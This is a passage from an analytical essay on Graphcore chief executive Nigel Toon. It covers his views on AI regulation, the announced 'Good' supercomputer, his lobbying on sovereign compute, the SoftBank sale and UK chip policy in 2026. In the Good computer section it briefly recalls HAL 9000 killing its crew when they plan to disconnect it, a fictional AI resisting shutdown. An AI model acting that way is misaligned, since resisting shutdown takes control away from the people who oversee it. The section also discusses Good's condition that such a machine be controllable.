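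Toon argues that governments lack the skills to write good AI rules, so they will rely on the leading technology companies, which may end up with rules that keep new competitors out. He therefore warns readers to be "very wary" of technology leaders who ask for regulation. He proposes an independent international institution that would go further than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. The institution would help set and maintain standards, and it would have links to intergovernmental bodies so that no country could bend the rules to suit its own companies.

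The premise about government skills now looks wrong, at least in Britain. The government launched what is now the AI Security Institute at the same Bletchley summit. The institute has the expertise to test advanced models, though it answers to only one country.

Toon's worry about corporate influence is more convincing, but it also applies to his own plan, because he wants the technology industry to co-sponsor the institution. He says companies would have a commercial interest in keeping it independent, just as economies benefit from independent central banks. The industry might well gain from public trust, but a single company could still do better by weakening the rules for itself while its competitors protected the industry's reputation.

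Toon had a commercial interest of his own, since rules that protect new entrants would have suited Graphcore well. In UKTN's *Getting AI safety right* (2023), a podcast from the same month, he warned against letting Big Tech shape regulation and complained that Nvidia had "almost a monopoly position". He may still be right about Big Tech, but lawmakers should discount his advice a little for the same reason he gives for discounting that of larger companies.

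Toon doesn't expect every country to reach the same answer. In an interview for *Who knows what you are thinking?* (Byrne, 2024), he said that different beliefs and values drive how governments regulate, citing China, which tightly controls how people use technology and the internet.

### The risk of falling behind

Toon uses the phrase "existential risk" for something quite different from Russell's concern. In his summit article, he says the biggest existential risk to companies and countries is that they "fall behind in the race to develop and deploy AI systems". He reasons that AI will raise productivity more than any earlier technology, so those who are late will lose more than ever before. In the book's introduction, he mentions an intelligence explosion that could make humans obsolete, but he counts it among "hypothetical Doomsday scenarios" and promises good reasons for optimism.

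Toon concedes in the same paragraph that a race makes control harder, since everyone has a reason to skip the checks. He writes that fear of falling behind may lead countries and companies to push ahead at speed and discover the problems later, and he proposes strong independent institutions as the remedy. But if falling behind really is the biggest risk, a government will be reluctant to let any institution slow its companies down. Toon's remedy therefore depends on institutions being strong enough to overcome a fear that he encourages.

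### The Good computer

Graphcore had also joined that race. In *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, published on 3 March 2022, Toon and Knowles (2022) promised a machine by 2024 that would "surpass the parametric capacity of the brain". It would perform more than 10 exaflops, or 10 billion billion operations per second, hold up to 4 petabytes of memory and support models with 500 trillion parameters. They expected it to cost about $120 million, depending on the configuration.

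Toon and Knowles say the brain has more than 100 trillion parameters, by which they mean roughly the connections between its neurons. By that count, their machine could hold a model about five times the size of the brain. The comparison is loose, because a parameter count measures how much a network can store and is a poor guide to how well it reasons. Knowles went further in an interview with AIwire (2022), saying that Graphcore was working on a machine "that would surpass the capability of a human brain".

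Graphcore doesn't appear to have built it. The design needed a new generation of IPU, and the company never released a successor to Bow. It would also have needed a very different kind of customer, since one machine would have cost about 44 times Graphcore's 2022 revenue. At Bow's 0.9 GB per chip, the machine's 4 petabytes of memory would have taken more than four million chips, so nearly all of it would have had to sit outside the processors, and external memory was already the IPU's weak point.

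The name honours I. J. "Jack" Good, a Bletchley Park codebreaker who wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Good expected that such a machine could repeatedly improve its own design and far surpass its creators. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, quotes Good's best-known line, that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

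Toon and Knowles cite the 1965 paper but leave out the condition, and their announcement has no plan for controlling the models that would run on the machine. Toon could defend this on his own principles. He places responsibility on those who develop or use AI systems, and Graphcore was arguably doing neither, because it was selling hardware, which he has called the "picks and shovels" of the AI boom.

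That defence works if AI remains a tool, but Good described a machine that might not. The announcement also credits Good with advising Stanley Kubrick on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its crew when they plan to disconnect it.

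## Sovereign compute: Toon's case and British policy

A year after announcing the Good computer, Toon saw a chance to supply a publicly funded supercomputer. In March 2023 the British government promised £900 million for public computing, including an exascale machine, which can do a billion billion high-precision calculations per second. Toon wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asking for a large share of the money to go to British technology companies.

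His request is part of a wider debate about sovereign compute, meaning computing capacity a country can rely on and direct. The government has struggled to define the idea. In Hansard's *Tuesday 10th March 2026* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah quotes the digital minister's admission that there is "no single internationally recognised definition of digital sovereignty".

### Location, ownership and design

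People call computing capacity sovereign when the machines are in the country, when a national body owns or controls them, or when domestic engineers designed the chips. A machine in Britain is subject to British law, and a British owner can decide who uses it. British-designed chips make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers for its next machine.

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, meets the tests of location and ownership but not design, because it runs on about 5,400 Nvidia chips. If the United States stopped Nvidia from exporting to Britain, Isambard-AI would keep running, but Britain couldn't expand it with the same hardware. Nvidia's *‘AI Maker, Not an AI Taker’* nevertheless describes what Britain is building with the company's support as "sovereign compute infrastructure", a definition that suits Nvidia's interests as a foreign supplier.

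Graphcore's IPU has almost the opposite problem. Engineers in Bristol designed it, but a factory in Taiwan makes it and SoftBank owns Graphcore. A British university that has bought IPUs controls those machines, but SoftBank decides whether to make another chip and who can buy it.

Fractile, the British inference-chip designer, is harder to classify. The backers of its $720 million round include the government's Sovereign AI fund and the state-owned British Business Bank, but also CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company, and the American firms Lightspeed and Redpoint. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts the round at over £500 million and the company's value at over £5 billion. On those figures, the round's investors bought roughly a tenth of Fractile in total, so the state's new stake must be smaller. That wouldn't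 normally let it stop a foreign takeover, though the government has separate legal powers to block one on security grounds.

Sovereignty is therefore a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers, and all three cases fall between the two.

### What Toon asked for

Toon had made part of his case to Parliament a year before the letter. On 8 March 2022, he told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that he sat on the board of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, and on the Prime Minister's Business Council (transcript, *Delivering a UK science and technology strategy*, 2022). When a peer asked what the government had done to help build Graphcore, he answered "nothing". He said 15 slides could raise $30 million from venture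 capitalists, while 200 slides might get a few hundred thousand from a British public scheme.

Toon thought Britain had plenty of money for young companies but far too little for the large later funding rounds that pay for expansion. Canada's Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had led Graphcore's last big round. Toon asked why pensioners in other countries should benefit from Graphcore's success instead of British ones, and he wanted British pension funds to invest in growing businesses instead of property.

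In *Open letter to the UK Prime Minister on investment in Exascale compute*, Toon (2023) agreed with the government's review that Britain would keep declining unless it built more computing capacity. But he feared that Nvidia would quickly take most of the budget. He said it had been supplying researchers with cheap GPUs, which shaped their habits and shut out other suppliers. He argued that government purchases from British companies would also train engineers who might found their own companies, as Arm's engineers had.

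Toon wanted the government to reserve "a large percentage" of the system budget for British technology companies and to include British AI chips alongside ordinary processors and GPUs. He also urged it to "resist the lure" of large foreign companies. Graphcore offered to reserve up to 3,000 IPUs that were already installed in a data centre in South Wales.

This argument is mainly about jobs, skills and competition. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* (2026) adds a security argument based on an incident in June 2026. A US export order banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, and the company switched them off for all customers worldwide. With British-owned machines, British users would still have lost access to those models, which Anthropic controls, but they could have run a model with freely downloadable weights on hardware that a foreign company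 couldn't switch off.

Toon also had a lot to gain. At Graphcore's 2021 list price of about $150,000 for 16 chips, 3,000 IPUs would have cost about $28 million, or ten times the company's 2022 revenue. His seat at UKRI was a possible conflict of interest, since UKRI was starting its formal approvals for the exascale project the month he wrote the letter. He signed it as Graphcore's chief executive and didn't mention UKRI, which he should have done if he was still on its board. There is no sign that he used the position to help Graphcore, and an open letter is at least a public way to lobby.

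Sunak doesn't appear to have replied publicly, and the government didn't reserve a share for British chips. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2025), the public AI Research Resource then consisted of Isambard-AI and Dawn, a machine in Cambridge. Dawn uses Intel chips, so neither machine runs on British ones. A timeline by Parsons, who runs Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, shows that the government chose Edinburgh for the exascale machine in October 2023 and that a new government shelved the project in August 2024.

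### Would British chips have been a good buy?

Researchers mostly want machines that run the code they already have, usually written for Nvidia's CUDA. In three months, over 200 start-ups applied for more than 67 million hours of GPU time on the public machines, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That would keep about 7,600 GPUs running non-stop for a year, more than Isambard-AI contains. The applications show demand for computing time, but they are weaker evidence of what users would choose if they had alternatives, because the programme was offering GPU time.

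Toon replies that Nvidia's low prices helped create this demand, and that popular AI tools have since adapted to what GPUs do well. He could be right, and a public machine with some IPUs would have let researchers try them without buying any. He cited three American national laboratories that had done this. But Graphcore sold so little in 2022 that the laboratories can't have bought many IPUs that year. They are a good precedent for a small trial, but not for spending a large part of £900 million.

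The exascale machine also had to do more than AI. HPC-UK's *UK Exascale Project Summary* (2023) lists traditional modelling and simulation among the government's requirements and notes that this might affect the choice of technology. Such work often needs 64-bit numbers, while Graphcore built the IPU for 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The Next Platform suggested that Graphcore might pitch to supply the machine and pointed to the Good computer, but the 10 exaflops promised for Good were in lower-precision AI arithmetic. Toon had asked for IPUs alongside other chips, so the requirement limited how many IPUs the machine could use but did not rule them out.

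Reserving money for British suppliers could also mean paying more for less performance. Suppliers that face less competition have less reason to cut prices, and Toon attached no performance condition to the share he wanted. The IPU was already a poor fit for large language models.

His best answer is that the state would get skilled engineers as well as computers. His and Knowles's careers support this. American companies had bought both of Knowles's earlier start-ups, yet he and Toon then founded another chip company in Bristol. But the same history suggests that foreign takeovers harm a country's skills less than Toon's letter implied.

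Designing chips at home also leaves Britain dependent on foreign factories. In Hansard's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes a ladder of sovereignty whose third rung is to "build British" in critical parts of the technology. He accepts, however, that "we cannot make everything here". A blockade of Taiwan would stop deliveries of both IPUs and Nvidia's best chips.

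A British designer would still give the country some protection against a different danger, a foreign government telling its own chip companies not to sell to Britain. It would also give Britain something its allies need, which is useful in a dispute. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends going further and building shared capability with European and Commonwealth partners, because no ally could pay for it alone. That seems more realistic than independence, although Britain would have to rely on its partners.

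Toon was right that British pension funds had moved money away from British companies. City AM's *‘Pension funds need to invest in UK growth’* reports that UK shares fell from about half of British insurance and pension portfolios to 4% over two decades, and that holdings in unlisted companies were even smaller. Mishcon de Reya's *The tech drain and what we can do about it* (2025) describes a November 2025 Lords report that still called the failure to expand science and technology companies part of a "national crisis of growth".

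But pension trustees have to look after savers, and Graphcore turned out to be an awkward example for Toon to use because it sold for less than its investors had put in. British pensioners might have lost money if their funds had backed it. One loss doesn't show that pension funds should avoid young companies, since a fund that backs many of them expects most of its profit to come from a few. But such a fund needs people who can judge the technology. Suranga Chandratillake, a venture capitalist who gave evidence alongside Toon, told the Lords that the typical British late-stage investor had no background in technology or science. He considered this a bigger obstacle than money.

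### The security review and the sale

When Graphcore was worth $2.8 billion, Toon had no intention of letting it fall into foreign ownership and was aiming for a stock market listing, according to an article on the company's website. In his 2023 letter, written 15 months before SoftBank bought Graphcore, he complained that British inventions were too often "edged-out or bought-out by overseas rivals".

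Under the National Security and Investment Act, ministers could have blocked the sale or attached conditions to it if it threatened national security. Toon told Sifted that the government had approved the deal after a security review and that the competition authority had cleared it too. The Cabinet Office wouldn't discuss individual cases, but told UKTN (2024) that it welcomed foreign investment that supported Britain and would intervene when it had concerns.

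Approval is weak evidence that the deal was good for the country. According to the law firm Paul Hastings' *UK blocks transfer of graphene assets on national security grounds*, more than 95% of transactions are cleared within the first 30 working days of review, and prohibitions are rare. The Act is also about security, so ministers couldn't have used it simply to keep a promising company British.

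Toon told the BBC that the sale was "really positive for the UK" because it brought in new investment. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, welcomed the end of uncertainty for Graphcore's staff but called the sale a reminder of the work needed to make Britain the best place to grow a business. Among analysts, Ben Barringer of Quilter Cheviot called it "another bitter blow" to British financial markets, where there had been hopes of a big technology listing, while Dan Ridsdale of Edison Group thought it was good news because Graphcore had found an owner willing to take the risk.

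SoftBank's spending since the sale has so far proved Toon right about investment, although some of the growth is abroad. Britain has lost control of the company and will miss out on most of the profit if its next chip succeeds. But by 2024 Graphcore was running out of money, and no British rescuer had publicly come forward. Without SoftBank, it would probably have closed or been sold to another foreign buyer, so any loss of a national asset had mostly happened before the security review began.

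### British policy in 2026

The government has since become much more willing to buy British chips. *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a response to losing Graphcore to SoftBank and another chip company, Alphawave, to the American firm Qualcomm. On 8 June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a sovereign compute strategy to support British AI start-ups, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026).

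The government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published the same day, sets out the £1.1 billion package. Most of the money, £750 million, is for a new AI supercomputer that combines several kinds of chip. Another £120 million supports the development of new hardware, and £80 million pays for training. The British Business Bank will invest up to £150 million in a hardware fund run by the American investors Playground Global.

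Of the supercomputer money, the government set aside £400 million for specialised chips, starting with £150 million for new inference chips. It is buying these through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed specification. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* says the hardware must outperform the current state of the art. That requirement answers the worry about paying more for less much better than anything in Toon's letter does. Concentrating on inference also makes CUDA less of an obstacle.

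The government planned to award the contracts in summer 2026 but announced them on 6 December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) names three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, as the winners of contracts worth £146.8 million in total. Lumai's processors calculate with light. The government doesn't expect the supercomputer until 2030, so it will be some time before anyone knows whether the purchases were good value.

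These contracts closely resemble Toon's main request. They come to about a fifth of the supercomputer's budget, with another £250 million of specialised chips still to buy. The mixed design provides the variety he wanted. In the plan, ministers also say they want pension funds to supply more long-term capital.

Other parts of the policy differ from what Toon proposed. The government still wants foreign technology companies in Britain, and in the week of the announcement the American chipmaker AMD promised to invest £2 billion over five years, according to DataCentreNews UK's *Starmer opens London Tech Week with AI investment push* (2026). The state's investments in Fractile and OLIX are closer to Chandratillake's advice to the Lords to create a public fund for late-stage companies. Toon had asked the state to be a customer and pension funds to be the investors. Several people had been making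 similar arguments for years, so the plan's resemblance to Toon's letter is no evidence that the letter influenced it.

### BlankPage Capital

When he left Graphcore in July 2026, Toon announced that he had co-founded BlankPage Capital, a venture capital firm that will help semiconductor and AI companies grow. He wrote that Britain and Europe need "many more companies like Graphcore".

BlankPage could address the shortage of later-stage funding that Toon described to the Lords if it raises enough to join large rounds. Fractile's last round alone was over £500 million, and a small fund would mostly add to the early-stage money that Toon thought Britain already had. He can also offer founders his experience of seeing a chip company raise hundreds of millions of dollars and then fail to find enough customers. He still has a commercial interest in British chip policy, because government contracts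 could raise the value of the kind of company BlankPage plans to back.
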